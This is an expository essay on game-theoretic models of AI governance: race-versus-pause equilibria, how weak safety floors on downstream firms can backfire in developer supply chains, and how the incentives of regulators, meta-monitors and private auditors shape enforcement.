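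| Assumptions | Only racing is stable | Both are stable | Only pausing is stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, low uncertainty | Cost below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Above 8.9 |
| Winner's advantage cut to 0.7 | Below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | Above 5.9 |
| Uncertainty doubled | Below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | Above 2.2 |
| Risk from racing cut to 5% | Below 2.9 | 2.9 to 5.2 | Above 5.2 |

A catastrophe three times as bad as winning is good falls in the middle column in three of the four rows and in the last column in the other. When the states' capabilities are unequal, one may pause while the other races. If the cost is 2.5 and one state has a lead large enough to win 88% of contests when both move at the same pace, the leader pauses and the laggard races, each regardless of what the other does.

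The last column depends on the questionable assumption that a state that pauses can still win the race. In the first row, a state that pauses while an equal rival races wins 18% of the time, and because it wins safely, its pause lowers the overall risk. But a state that had really stopped developing superintelligence could not win. If that 18% becomes zero, the harm from a catastrophe no longer affects the decision, as in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Racing is then always the best reply to racing, and the last column disappears. The middle column remains, so a mutual moratorium can still be stable, but the states would have to agree on it and verify each other's compliance.

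Whether restraint by one side helps may depend on whether that side is ahead. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can change speed at any moment while safety research advances steadily. Disaster becomes possible when the more capable firm gets ahead of safety, so a leader that slows down removes the danger until its rival catches up. In the simplest version, the chance of disaster per unit of time is a constant λ (unrelated to the λ of quantal response) whenever capability exceeds safety. Let *g* be the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed, α the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. Then

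- below λ = (1 − *g*)(α − β), keeping pace with safety is not a stable outcome and the firms race;
- between that value and (1 − *g*)α, both racing and keeping pace are equilibria;
- above (1 − *g*)α, keeping pace is an equilibrium and all-out racing is not.

With α = 2, β = 1 and safety research at half speed, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. At 90% speed, the boundaries fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain because a firm that keeps pace with it gives up less growth.

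In the middle region, the payoffs from racing and slowing down can be very close. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader whose rival never slows down gets 0.3448 by racing and 0.3396 by slowing down until the rival catches up. The difference is 1.5%, much smaller than the likely error in any estimate of AI companies' future profits.

Secrecy also matters in this region. If firms can see each other's models only at deployment, some time after development, a firm that breaks an agreement builds up a lead before its rival can respond. With the figures above, safety research at half speed, a discount rate of 3 and a constant λ of 0.9, the paper's formula implies that the firms can sustain restraint only if this delay is shorter than about 0.6 units of time. One unit is the time a firm at top speed needs to raise its capability by one. A disclosure rule that cut the delay from 0.8 to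 0.4 would make restraint possible without a fine, although racing would also remain an equilibrium.

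## Deciding which AI developer a safety rule should bind

Many AI firms work on the same product one after the other, unlike the rivals in an AI race, who build competing products. A company that sells software for summarising doctors' notes will probably start from a general-purpose model made by a large developer and adapt it for clinics. Lawmakers who want the software to be safe can put duties on the model's developer, on the software company or on both, and a duty on one firm can change how much the other does about safety.

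Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari modelled this choice as a game in *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* (2026). They found that a weak rule that binds only the second firm can leave the product less safe than no rule would, which they call *backfiring*. Their 2025 draft of the same title includes a version small enough to solve by hand, in which the firms choose only a level of safety.

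### The game

The players are a *generalist*, G, who makes the general-purpose model, and a *domain specialist*, D, who adapts it.

1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety, or *floor*, for G's model, for D's finished product, or for both.
2. G raises safety from zero to a level β₀, or abstains.
3. D sees β₀ and raises safety to β₁, or abstains.
4. The product earns revenue. G gets a share δ of it, and D gets the rest.

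If either firm abstains, both get nothing. Revenue is *r* for each unit of final safety, and each firm's cost grows with the square of the safety it adds:

G's payoff = δ*r*β₁ − *c*₀β₀²

D's payoff = (1 − δ)*r*β₁ − *c*₁(β₁ − β₀)²

If *r*, *c*₀ and *c*₁ are 1 and δ is one half, we can solve the game by working backwards from D's move. Once D has added *x*, a little more safety brings in 0.5 per unit and costs 2*x* per unit, so D stops at *x* = 0.25 no matter what G did. G can predict this and faces the same trade-off, so it also adds 0.25. Final safety is 0.5, and each firm earns 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.1875.

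### A floor on D alone

Suppose the regulator requires D's product to reach 0.49, slightly below the 0.5 it already reaches. G can now invest nothing and leave D to meet the requirement alone. D's share of the revenue would be 0.245 and its cost 0.49² = 0.2401, leaving a profit of 0.0049. D complies because this is better than abstaining. G earns 0.245 at no cost, and safety falls to 0.49.

The same thing happens with any floor between 0.375 and 0.5. If G does nothing and D brings the product up to a floor of θ, G earns θ/2, which is more than 0.1875 when θ is above 0.375. If θ is below 0.375, G keeps investing and the rule changes nothing. The product loses the most safety, a quarter, when the floor is just above 0.375.

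A floor above 0.5 makes the product safer. D can't meet it alone without making a loss, so G contributes just enough to keep D in the market, and D only breaks even.

| Floor | G adds | D adds | Final safety | G earns | D earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.4 on D | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 0.49 on D | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.0049 |
| 1 on D | 0.293 | 0.707 | 1 | 0.414 | 0 |
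| 0.5 on G | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
| 0.5 on G, 1 on D | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

G therefore has a reason to lobby for strict rules on its own customers. Its favourite floor for D works out at 1.125, which would earn G about 0.42, more than twice what it gets with no rule. (Above a floor of 2, the firms can't both break even, and there is no product.)

A floor on G alone can't backfire, because D adds 0.25 to whatever G supplies. It does shift profit from G to D.

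### Binding both firms

In the last row of the table, both firms earn more than they would with no rule, even though the two floors only take options away from them.

Without a rule, each firm pays for all of its own safety work but gets only half of the revenue it brings in, so each does too little even to maximize their joint profit. If both add *x*, they earn 2*x* − 2*x*² between them, which is highest when *x* is 0.5. They could promise each other to add 0.5, but once G has done so, D earns 0.3125 by adding 0.25 and only 0.25 by adding 0.5. G knows this, and would then earn 0.1875 by adding 0.25 and only 0.125 by adding 0.5, so it never makes the larger investment.

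The floors solve the problem by making both promises binding. Laufer and colleagues call this use of regulation a *commitment device*, and it gives firms a selfish reason to ask for regulation.

A floor of 1 on D alone also produces a safety level of 1, so the advantage of binding both firms in this example is financial. Their combined profit is 0.5 instead of 0.414, and D makes a profit. Under the rule on D alone, D only breaks even, so if its costs turn out slightly higher than the regulator estimated, it quits and there is no product.

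Another simple way to repair a weak rule on D, though it isn't in the paper, is to forbid G from doing less than it does now. If G must add at least *g*, it earns θ/2 − *g*² by free-riding, so the rule on D backfires only when θ is above 0.375 + 2*g*². The harmful floors are those between 0.455 and 0.5 when *g* is 0.2, and there are none when *g* is 0.25.

### How general the results are

Laufer and colleagues proved two theorems about the safety-only game. Both assume that costs are quadratic, revenue is proportional to safety, and each firm gets some of the revenue.

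- **Backfiring.** There is always some floor on D, below the level of safety that the firms reach with no rule, that makes the product less safe.
- **Mutual benefit.** There is always some small ε for which both firms gain from a floor on G that is ε above its unregulated level and a floor on D that is 2ε above the unregulated level of the product.

In the example, each firm's gain from the second kind of rule is 0.5ε − ε². The gain is positive for any ε below 0.5 and highest at ε = 0.25, which gives the floors of 0.5 and 1.

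The theorems prove that harmful floors exist but not how many there are, which depends partly on how the firms share revenue. By the same arithmetic as before, floors start to backfire at 0.45 if G gets 20% of the revenue and at about 0.30 if G gets 80%.

The example fixes the split at one half, but the draft lets the firms bargain over it after they learn the floors and before they invest. If they choose the split that maximises their combined profit, the floor of 0.49 on D still backfires. G takes 87.75% of the revenue, each firm adds 0.245, and D earns nothing. If they choose the split that is best for whichever firm earns less, G takes 25.5% of the revenue, according to a hand calculation. G again adds nothing, and each firm earns about 0.125, so the weak rule now hurts both. With this kind of bargaining, the range of harmful floors narrows to between about 0.43 and 0.5, because at lower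 floors the firms can agree on a split that keeps G investing. The 2026 paper, which simulated 49,686 games with different floors and splits, similarly found that backfiring was confined to a narrow range and had modest effects, while mutual benefit occurred over a wider range.

### Adding performance

In the full version of the game, the firms choose a level of performance as well as a level of safety. Adding *x* units of performance and *y* units of safety costs a firm

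*ax*² + 2*kxy* + *by*²,

where each firm has its own *a*, *b* and *k*. If *k* is negative, work on one makes the other cheaper. If *k* is positive, they interfere, as when a filter against harmful answers also blocks useful ones. Let a unit of performance earn *p* and a unit of safety earn *s*. Backfiring is then certain to occur at some floor if, for both firms, *k* is smaller than each of

√(*ab*), *as*/*p* and *bp*/*s*.

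This condition ensures that both firms invest in both qualities when there is no rule. If every other number is 1, *k* must be below 1. When interference is stronger than that, the firms may put all their money into performance, leaving no safety for a weak rule to reduce. The theorem on mutual benefit requires the absolute value of *k* to be below the same three limits, so it does not cover some games in which safety work makes performance much cheaper. In those games, the market may already encourage enough joint investment.

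The published backfiring theorem mistakenly places the harmful floor just below β₀, the level that G reaches with no rule. In the example, β₀ is 0.25, and a floor just below it changes nothing. The proof in the June 2025 draft by Laufer and colleagues is meant to use a floor just below β₁, the level of the finished product, and the result holds with that correction.

Performance also lets G free-ride at higher safety floors. In the safety-only game, D can't do all the safety work once the floor is above 0.5. If performance is worth as much as safety and *k* is 0, D earns another 0.1875 from performance and can put it toward compliance, so G can leave all the safety work to D up to a floor of 0.75.

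### Testing the assumptions

One of the model's more important simplifications is that it treats the floors as impossible to break. Under the 0.49 rule, D would earn 0.0625 by stopping at 0.25, so a real regulator would have to deter D from doing so.

A more serious problem is that safety is a single number, which makes G's work and D's work interchangeable. When the floor of 0.49 backfires, final safety falls by only 2%, but G's contribution falls from 0.25 to zero. Laufer points out in *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* (Fast Company Middle East) that a downstream company can't easily identify weaknesses inherited from the base model. If D raises the score by working on other kinds of risk instead, the real loss could be much larger than 2%. But if the regulator's test detects inherited weaknesses and D can't fix them, D can't pass without G's help, and G can no longer free-ride.

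D also has to know how much G has done. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes an "accountability horizon", beyond which firms can see little of the chain past their own contractual partners. Even a direct customer may know little about how a model was trained. If G had added nothing but D believed it had added 0.25, D would add only its own usual 0.25. The product would then reach only 0.25, and D would unknowingly break the law.

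The model probably exaggerates backfiring because it has only one supplier. Under the 0.49 rule, D earns 0.0049 with a supplier that has done nothing and 0.1875 with one that has added 0.25 and takes the same share. D would switch if it could tell them apart. Laufer and colleagues also expect competition among model makers to reduce the effect, but haven't modelled it.

The game also leaves out liability. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the economist Steven Shavell's analysis of accident law to AI. When several parties can each reduce a harm, any party that escapes liability will tend to do too little. Making G liable helps in this game, but it doesn't stop every floor from backfiring. Suppose each unit of final safety saves G 0.5 in expected damages, on top of its share of revenue. With no floor, G now adds 0.5 and safety rises to 0.75. But floors on D between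 0.5 and 0.75 still backfire, because G benefits from safety whoever provides it.

Deployers can also free-ride. In the model in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), each deployer's checks help all the others, and no deployer checks anything if liability is weak enough. This is a reason to keep duties on D, whatever the law requires of G.

The game doesn't model customers' decisions. It assumes that revenue rises with safety, as if buyers could see each improvement and would pay for it. If buyers can't see safety, *s* is zero, and the firms invest in safety only if it makes performance cheaper. If it doesn't, the product has no safety to begin with, so a weak floor can't backfire by reducing it. Backfiring is therefore a danger mainly in markets that already reward some safety, and less so in those where the case for regulation is strongest.

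### A model without backfiring

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider that sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it for a customer chatbot. The chatbot lowers their costs but sometimes causes accidents, for example by giving bad legal advice about a cancelled booking. The provider invests in safety first. Each firm then negotiates an access fee, adds its own safety training and decides how much to sell. In this model, requiring a minimum level of safety from either the provider or the firms increases investment in safety, and even a weak minimum doesn't reduce it. But a strict minimum lowers profits, which may slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market.

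Tsoy attributes the difference to the earlier model's quadratic costs and to its not modelling competition and bargaining directly. But Laufer and colleagues did let the firms bargain, and the rule could still backfire. The timing of the bargaining may matter more. In their game, the firms agree on the split before G invests, so D bears the whole cost of making up for G's neglect. In Tsoy's, they negotiate after the provider has invested, so a provider that has invested little has less to sell.

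A small change to the worked example supports this explanation. Suppose G invests first, and the firms then agree on a lump-sum fee that divides the remaining profit equally. D now keeps all the revenue from any safety it adds, so without a rule it adds 0.5. G still adds 0.25, which brings final safety to 0.75. If the regulator sets a floor of 0.7 on D and G responds by doing nothing, G's income falls from 0.1875 to 0.105, because half of D's extra cost comes out of G's fee. G has no reason to cut back under any floor below 0.75.

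So the disagreement is partly about contracts. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2026) describes providers that charge for fine-tuning by the amount of data and for use by the volume of text. A small software company that pays standard rates has little chance of making the provider share its compliance costs, so it is closer to D in the original game. A hospital chain that negotiates its own terms is closer to the firms in Tsoy's game.

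In both models, the provider may invest too little because others get part of the benefit. Tsoy's model covers only everyday errors that more training data can reduce, and explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks.

Qian and colleagues also tested policies other than safety floors, in a market with two competing downstream firms and consumers who care about price and quality. Stronger competition on quality always benefited consumers, but stronger price competition did so only when computing or data preparation was expensive. This is because lower prices also weaken a firm's incentive to improve its product. If buyers treat safety as part of quality, publishing reliable test results might achieve some of what a safety floor is meant to.

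### Where the law puts the duties

No AI law has been in force long enough to show whether backfiring happens in practice, but Laufer and colleagues offer parallels from other industries. In the 1990s, American courts held the online service Prodigy liable for users' posts because it moderated them, while CompuServe escaped liability because it did not. This is an example of a legal rule discouraging care, but the liability came from Prodigy's own moderation, and nobody else had a duty to moderate. Amazon's use of delivery contractors is a closer match. After fatal crashes, Amazon has argued that the contractor is responsible, although investigators found that Amazon's own policies put contractors under pressure. But nobody has shown that the roads would have been safer with no rules for contractors.

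American bills have taken both approaches. Carnegie Endowment (2025) compares California's SB 1047, which was aimed at models and did not become law, with a later bill, HB 1709, which was aimed at uses. In the game, a rule like SB 1047 corresponds to a floor on G, which can't backfire but doesn't lead D to do any extra work. A rule on uses corresponds to a floor on D, and its effect depends on how strict it is.

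The EU's AI Act places different duties on providers of general-purpose models, providers of AI systems and deployers, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026). Makers of the most powerful models, for example, must track and report serious incidents, as LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains. That duty falls on G, but it isn't a safety floor in the game's sense, because a company could report every incident on time without making its model any safer.

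Under the Act, a downstream company that turns a general-purpose system into a high-risk one becomes its legal provider, and the original provider, G, has to help it comply. But G escapes that duty if it has "clearly specified" that nobody should adapt its system for high-risk use. A sentence in the terms of service could then leave the downstream company to meet the high-risk requirements without help. If the model's assumptions hold, this threatens safety when those requirements are weaker than the level of safety the two companies would have reached anyway. When the requirements are stronger, the product still becomes safer, but the downstream company's profit shrinks.

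Liability law reaches companies further up the supply chain. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive extends strict liability, which doesn't depend on fault, to makers of defective components and software, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). California's lawsuit against OpenAI is testing how far existing American law can hold a developer responsible for what its agents do.

There are reasons to divide duties even if backfiring never occurs. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) observes that users know best how they will use a system but may not know about flaws that arose earlier in the chain. If one party bears the whole burden, it must answer for things it cannot see or control.

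A regulator who still wants to bind only downstream companies would need to know how safe their products already are and how much of that safety comes from the model maker. Companies hold most of that information, and the model maker gains if the minimum safety level required of downstream companies is slightly too low.

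## Including the regulators and auditors as players

The models so far have mostly treated enforcement as automatic. In the two-firm example, the inspector was only a probability of detection, and in the supply-chain game nobody could break the safety floors. In practice, somebody has to look for a violation, prove it and impose the penalty, and that person may have reasons not to.

Hurwicz took this problem as the subject of his Nobel lecture. Plato's character Glaucon thought it absurd that a guardian should need a guard. The Roman poet Juvenal doubted that a husband could keep his wife faithful by setting guards over her, because the guards would need guarding too. If Juvenal was right, every guard needs another guard, and Hurwicz notes that this chain usually can't go on forever.

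Modellers usually end the chain of oversight by leaving the last overseer out of the game and assuming that it does its job. This is reasonable for parking fines in a city with working courts, but whether a new AI regulator will do its job is much of what the analyst wants to find out.

### A law as a change of expectations

Mailath, Morris and Postlewaite (2016) take the objection further in *Laws and Authority*, arguing that passing a law does not by itself change anyone's payoffs. A fine of 10 in a payoff table stands for the actions of inspectors, judges and bailiffs whom the analyst has left out of the game. They could have taken the same money from the same firm before the law existed, and they can decline to take it afterwards.

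They make the point precise with a "Game of Life" that includes everybody and every physically possible action. Its outcomes depend only on what people do, so a statute can't add a move or change a consequence, and the equilibria are the same whatever the legislature enacts. Suppose everyone pays 12.27% of their income in tax because judges jail those who don't, and judges do this because they would lose their posts if they refused. If this behaviour is an equilibrium when there is a tax law, it would still be one if the law didn't exist.

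People can therefore ignore a law that is in force or follow one that is not. Shops in Connecticut openly sold contraceptives for years despite a state law banning them. People in California went on applying Mexican law long after the United States took the territory from Mexico.

Laws still matter in this account because they coordinate expectations. Mailath and colleagues compare a legislature to a man who proposes a restaurant to friends who all want to eat together. Nobody has to go, but each friend does because the others will. As an exception, they admit that a law may change payoffs directly by making people feel guilty. The delta parameter in the institutional grammar represents this kind of change.

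Basu (2018), in *The Republic of Beliefs*, calls this the "ink on paper" critique of the usual economics of law, which simply subtracts an expected fine from the gains of breaking a rule. In his three-player example, two players can comply or violate, and the third can be read as an enforcer who either ignores violations or fines each violator 2. The enforcer's payoff is listed last.

| | Enforcer ignores | Enforcer fines |
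|---|---|---|
| Both comply | 7, 7, 0 | 7, 7, 1 |
| Only the first violates | 8, 1, 2 | 6, 1, 1 |
| Only the second violates | 1, 8, 2 | 1, 6, 1 |
| Both violate | 2, 2, 2 | 0, 0, 1 |

If the two players and the enforcer all choose at the same time, there are two equilibria without random choices. In one, both players violate the rule and the enforcer ignores it. In the other, both comply and the enforcer is ready to fine them if they don't. A new law can move the group from the bad equilibrium to the good one without changing any of the payoffs in the table, if each of the three expects the other two to switch.

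However, the good equilibrium is not subgame-perfect if the enforcer chooses after seeing what the others have done. The enforcer gets 2 by ignoring a violation and 1 by fining it. The other players can foresee that it will ignore violations, so each violates, and only the bad outcome is subgame-perfect. To prevent this, somebody else has to make the enforcer lose more than 1 for ignoring a violation.

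Some experimental evidence supports the idea that words alone can select an equilibrium. In *Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance*, McAdams and Nadler had people play a game in which each player wants the other to back down. When a third party's message pointed to one equilibrium, the players tended to end up there, even when they knew a random device had picked the message. But the message only had to select between outcomes that were already stable. In *Republic of Beliefs*, Dasgupta and Radoniqi (2021) manipulated people's beliefs about the legal environment and concluded that introducing an anti-corruption law is not enough by itself, especially where leakage in enforcement is high.

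In Hadfield and Weingast's model, the wording of a rule matters because enforcers have to coordinate. People punish together only if they share a view of what deserves punishment, and a legal institution can supply that view if its rules are stable, open, general and clear. A promise that companies "will aim to" do something is not clear, so an official who wants to act on a breach can't be confident that colleagues and courts will agree that one occurred.

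### Rules or equilibria?

The same issue bears on the disagreement between Hurwicz and Schotter over whether an institution is the rules or the stable behaviour under them. If it is the rules, their enforcement is a separate question. The economist Masahiko Aoki was closer to Schotter, and defined an institution as people's shared beliefs about how everyone will play, which their behaviour keeps confirming. Greif and Kingston's *Institutions* discusses both views. On the equilibrium view, which Schotter and Aoki share, the enforcers' behaviour is part of the institution, so a theory has to explain why they enforce the rules.

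A list of rules doesn't explain why the Connecticut ban had no effect. But we still need the rules, because a stable pattern of behaviour doesn't explain what makes one person who takes your money an inspector and another a thief. The philosophers Frank Hindriks and Francesco Guala combine the two views by treating institutions as rules that people have reason to follow when others follow them too.

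Under the combined view, drafters can test their text by asking whether the people who must obey it and the people who must enforce it would each have an interest in doing so. This requires adding the enforcers to the game.

### A monitor for the monitor

Montes and colleagues included a monitor as a player in their version of Axelrod's norms game. One player can break a norm, which raises that player's payoff by 3 and lowers each of the others' by 1. The monitor notices 60% of the time and can then punish the offender. Punishing lowers the offender's payoff by 9 and the monitor's by 2.

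The monitor who notices a breach has already lost 1 because of it. Punishing would raise the loss to 3, so the monitor does nothing, and the first player breaks the norm. A monitor who did punish would stop this, because the offender would then average

0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × (−6) = −2.4,

compared with 0 for keeping the norm.

They then added a second monitor to watch the first. This meta-monitor notices 60% of the first monitor's lapses and can take 9 from it, again losing 2 itself to do so. The predicted behaviour did not change, because the meta-monitor also prefers losing 1 to losing 3. The first monitor therefore faces no penalty, and the norm-breaker keeps breaking the norm.

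The result follows from giving the meta-monitor the same incentives as the first monitor, who was already failing. If the meta-monitor got more than 2 from punishing, whether as a bonus or as satisfaction, it would punish neglect. The first monitor would then lose 6.4 on average by neglecting a breach, but only 3 by punishing it. It would therefore punish breaches, so the first player would keep the norm and nobody would need to collect the bonus. Giving the same bonus to the first monitor would work equally well and make the meta-monitor unnecessary.

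Hurwicz suggested several places where the chain of guards can end. A parking-lot exit that slashes the tyres of cars leaving the wrong way needs no guard. Some officials, whom he called *intervenors*, care about the rules and have enough power to make others keep them, like the meta-monitor who enjoys punishing. Ambition can also lead officials to enforce the rules. In one of his examples, members of an agency shared their bribes with their supervisors until higher officials, many of them hoping for promotion, set up a sting. Guards can also watch each other in a circle, though three guards in a circle could agree to take bribes together.

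Voters are his most general answer, because they can dismiss the supervisors of corrupt officials and need no supervisor themselves, but they have to find out that something is wrong. Users of a product are in a similar position, since they can refuse to buy what a careless regulator has approved.

### An inspector who needs violations

*Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models users, AI developers and regulators together. Users choose whether to adopt a product, developers whether to comply with safety rules, and regulators whether to enforce them. The numbers below come from one of the paper's examples, except for the benefits of 4 to developers and regulators, which come from its other simulations.

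| Item | Value |
|---|---|
| Benefit to users of adopting a safe product | 4 |
| Benefit to the developer and to the regulator when users adopt | 4 each |
| Developer's cost of complying | 0.5 |
| Fine for a violation under an enforcing regulator | 1.5 |
| Regulator's cost of enforcing | 0.5 |
| Regulator's further cost of punishing a violator | 0.5 |
| Government's reward to a regulator for catching a violator | 2 |

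A regulator that enforces the rules catches every violation. Suppose first that users always adopt, which leaves a game between the developer and the regulator. Payoffs are listed with the developer's first.

| | Regulator enforces | Regulator doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer complies** | 3.5, 3.5 | 3.5, 4 |
| **Developer violates** | 2.5, 5 | 4, 4 |

No cell is stable. If developers comply, a regulator saves 0.5 by not enforcing. Once regulators stop enforcing, a developer saves 0.5 by violating. The reward then makes enforcement worthwhile again, which brings back compliance.

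The equilibrium is therefore a mixture. Let *z* be the share of regulators who enforce. A developer gets 3.5 by complying and 4 − 1.5*z* on average by violating. These are equal when

*z* = 0.5 / 1.5 = 1/3.

Let *w* be the share of developers who violate. A regulator gets 4 by not enforcing and 3.5(1 − *w*) + 5*w* by enforcing. These are equal when

*w* = 0.5 / (2 − 0.5) = 1/3.

In this example, a third of developers violate and a third of regulators enforce. In general, the enforcement rate is the cost of complying divided by the fine, and the violation rate is the cost of enforcing divided by the regulator's net reward for a catch.

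In this model, the size of the fine doesn't affect the violation rate. If the fine doubles to 3, developers are indifferent between complying and violating when only a sixth of regulators enforce. Enforcing still isn't worthwhile for regulators until a third of developers violate, so the higher fine reduces enforcement and leaves the violation rate unchanged.

| Change | Violations | Enforcement |
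|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 33% |
| Fine doubled to 3 | 33% | 17% |
| Cost of complying halved to 0.25 | 33% | 17% |
| Reward for a catch doubled to 4 | 14% | 33% |
| Cost of enforcing halved to 0.25 | 17% | 33% |

Making safety cheaper, like raising the fine, does not reduce violations, which fall only when the regulator's incentives change. If the reward is 1 or less, the regulator never gains by enforcing the rules, so every developer violates them however large the fine is. Alalawi and colleagues prove this for the case with no reward.

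This is consistent with the condition from the two-firm example, that the expected fine must exceed the gain from skipping the test. In that example, the designer set the inspection rate. A regulator who could credibly promise to enforce against 34% of developers would get full compliance here too, at a cost of 0.17 per developer. But once every developer complied, the regulator would do better to break the promise, so someone would have to check that the regulator kept it.

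The averages also hold if regulators and developers copy successful peers instead of calculating. Alalawi and colleagues find that the two groups' behaviour can then cycle endlessly, with enforcement rising after violations and falling after compliance. In their equations, the logarithm of the ratio of compliant to violating developers grows at 1.5*z* − 0.5. Over a complete cycle the ratio returns to its starting value, so the average growth is zero and the average *z* must be 1/3. The same argument gives an average violation rate of 1/3.

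Users who always adopt may be acting sensibly. With a third of products unsafe, adopting is worthwhile on average as long as a user loses less than 8 from an unsafe product. But some of the published simulations, which start from different mixtures of behaviour, end with no adoption, no enforcement and no safety work.

In this version, the state with full adoption, full compliance and no enforcement is unstable when unsafe products harm users, because by the paper's own equations a developer who faces no enforcement gains 0.5 by violating the rules. The paper's stability analysis wrongly lists this state as stable.

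### Users who check the regulator

In another design, regulators have public reputations, and users adopt a product only if its regulator enforces the rules. Alalawi and colleagues call this *conditional trust*. It gives the regulator a reason to enforce even when nobody is breaking the rules.

Suppose all users behave this way, all regulators enforce and all developers comply. The equilibrium takes three checks:

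- A regulator who stops enforcing loses its users and falls from 3.5 to 0.
- A developer who violates pays the fine and falls from 3.5 to 2.5.
- A user who refuses to adopt falls from 4 to 0.

Nobody gains by changing, so full compliance is an equilibrium. It doesn't even need the reward, which regulators never collect.

If enforcement costs 5, the same regulator gets 4 − 5 = −1 by enforcing and 0 by stopping, so it stops, and full compliance is no longer an equilibrium. The rewards could still make enforcement worthwhile if enough developers violated the rules. By the same calculation as before, regulators break even when two-thirds of developers do so, a level of violation that a legislature is unlikely to want.

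In simulations with 100 members in each group, conditional trust produced safe development at the low enforcement cost, whatever the reward and whether or not unsafe products harmed users. At the high cost, conditional trust didn't produce safe development and could even reduce adoption, because users who would have benefited somewhat from an imperfect product refused it when there was no credible regulator. Alalawi and colleagues consider high costs plausible for frontier AI, since evaluators compete with developers for computing power and skilled staff. They recommend building government capacity and subsidising promising evaluators.

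The mechanism also depends on how regulators are funded. The regulator earns its 4 only when people adopt the product. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025), which reuses these payoffs with language models as the players, suggests that the money could come from taxes on AI sales or from budgets that grow with adoption. An agency with a fixed budget would get 4 whether or not people adopted the product, and would save 0.5 by not enforcing.

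Suppose a share *s* of users adopt only under an enforcing regulator and the rest always adopt. When all developers comply, a regulator gets 3.5 by enforcing and 4(1 − *s*) by stopping, so it enforces if *s* is above 1/8. This calculation is not in the paper, but it suggests that a well-informed minority of users, such as large corporate customers, could keep regulators enforcing for everyone's benefit.

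The discerning minority may not last. If looking up a regulator's record takes any effort and every regulator has a good one, a user does slightly better by not looking. The discerning share can then shrink until it falls below 1/8 and regulators stop enforcing. In a second equilibrium, nobody adopts. Enforcement and safety work then earn nothing, so nobody starts them, and a new regulator would have to convince users before it had a record.

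*Trust or Check?* (2026) studies the users' side of this in a repeated game between users and developers. It defines trust as checking a partner less often, so users can trust too much. Making checking easier helps encourage trustworthy development and lets users match their trust to what developers deserve. If users stop checking altogether, the incentives on both sides let companies shift more and more risk onto users. A regulator's seal of approval could therefore do harm if it led users to stop checking for good.

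To tell good regulators from bad ones, users need information they can understand. Alalawi and colleagues propose a register that shows which evaluations cover each AI system. They also suggest that evaluators publish their planned tests in advance, so outsiders can see whether the evaluators looked hard enough. Academics and journalists, rather than users, could then do most of the reading.

### How to pay an auditor

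Governments may also leave the inspections to private firms. In a *regulatory market*, which Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed for AI in 2019, the government sets safety targets and AI companies must hire licensed private regulators to show that they meet the targets. Bova, Di Stefano and Han ask in *Both Eyes Open* (2023) how the government should pay these regulators, here called auditors.

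An auditor chooses whether to invest in good detection tools. A good auditor pays 1 for the tools and catches an unsafe company 60% of the time, while a poor auditor pays nothing and catches nobody. Companies see which kind they face before they decide how safe to be.

The government can offer a *bounty* for each unsafe company that the auditor catches. Or it can offer *vigilant pay*, which every auditor receives but loses if it misses an unsafe company. The table shows an auditor's profit when either payment is 1.2.

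| Companies are | Bounty, good auditor | Bounty, poor auditor | Vigilant pay, good auditor | Vigilant pay, poor auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a good auditor | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The bottom row matters most because it describes companies that respond to the threat of detection. Under a bounty, a good auditor deters these companies from breaking the rules, so it has paid for its tools but catches nobody and earns nothing. An auditor therefore does better by being ineffective. A larger bounty doesn't help, because the auditor collects it only when it catches a company.

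Vigilant pay rewards the auditor for the same success. If *g* is the payment, a good auditor gets *g* − 1 and a poor one loses the payment and gets 0. Investing is therefore worthwhile when *g* is above 1, the extra cost of being good. If a poor auditor has some chance *p* of catching an unsafe company, the condition becomes

*g* > (extra cost of being good) / (1 − *p*²).

The chance is squared because two companies compete in the model, and when both are unsafe, the auditor keeps its pay only if it catches both. With *p* = 0.3, the payment has to exceed about 1.10.

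Bova and colleagues also simulated 50 auditors and 50 companies that copy their more successful peers. Under the bounty, auditors stopped investing and companies behaved as if there were no auditors. At a 60% detection rate, the bounty would have to exceed 1.67 to cover the cost of the tools even if every company were reckless, and it was smaller than that. Under vigilant pay, many auditors invested in the cases where companies would otherwise take risks that society would prefer they avoid.

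Some auditors still kept doing poor work. As the top row of the table shows, if companies drift into being safe whatever the auditor does, a poor auditor keeps the full payment and saves the cost of the tools. Vigilant pay also slowed some companies down when the risk was too low to justify it. In the simulations, a detection rate of about 60% gave the best balance, because a much higher rate deterred companies from taking worthwhile risks.

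Bounties fail in this game, although a reward for catches held violations to a third in the previous one, because the two games differ in what developers can see. In the previous game, developers chose without knowing whether their regulator would enforce, so some guessed wrong and got caught. If they could see this, an enforcing regulator would face only compliant developers and get 3.5, while an idle one would get 4. The regulator would therefore stay idle, and every developer would violate. An inspector paid by bounties needs developers to be unsure whether it will enforce, while an auditor on vigilant pay gains from being known to be good.

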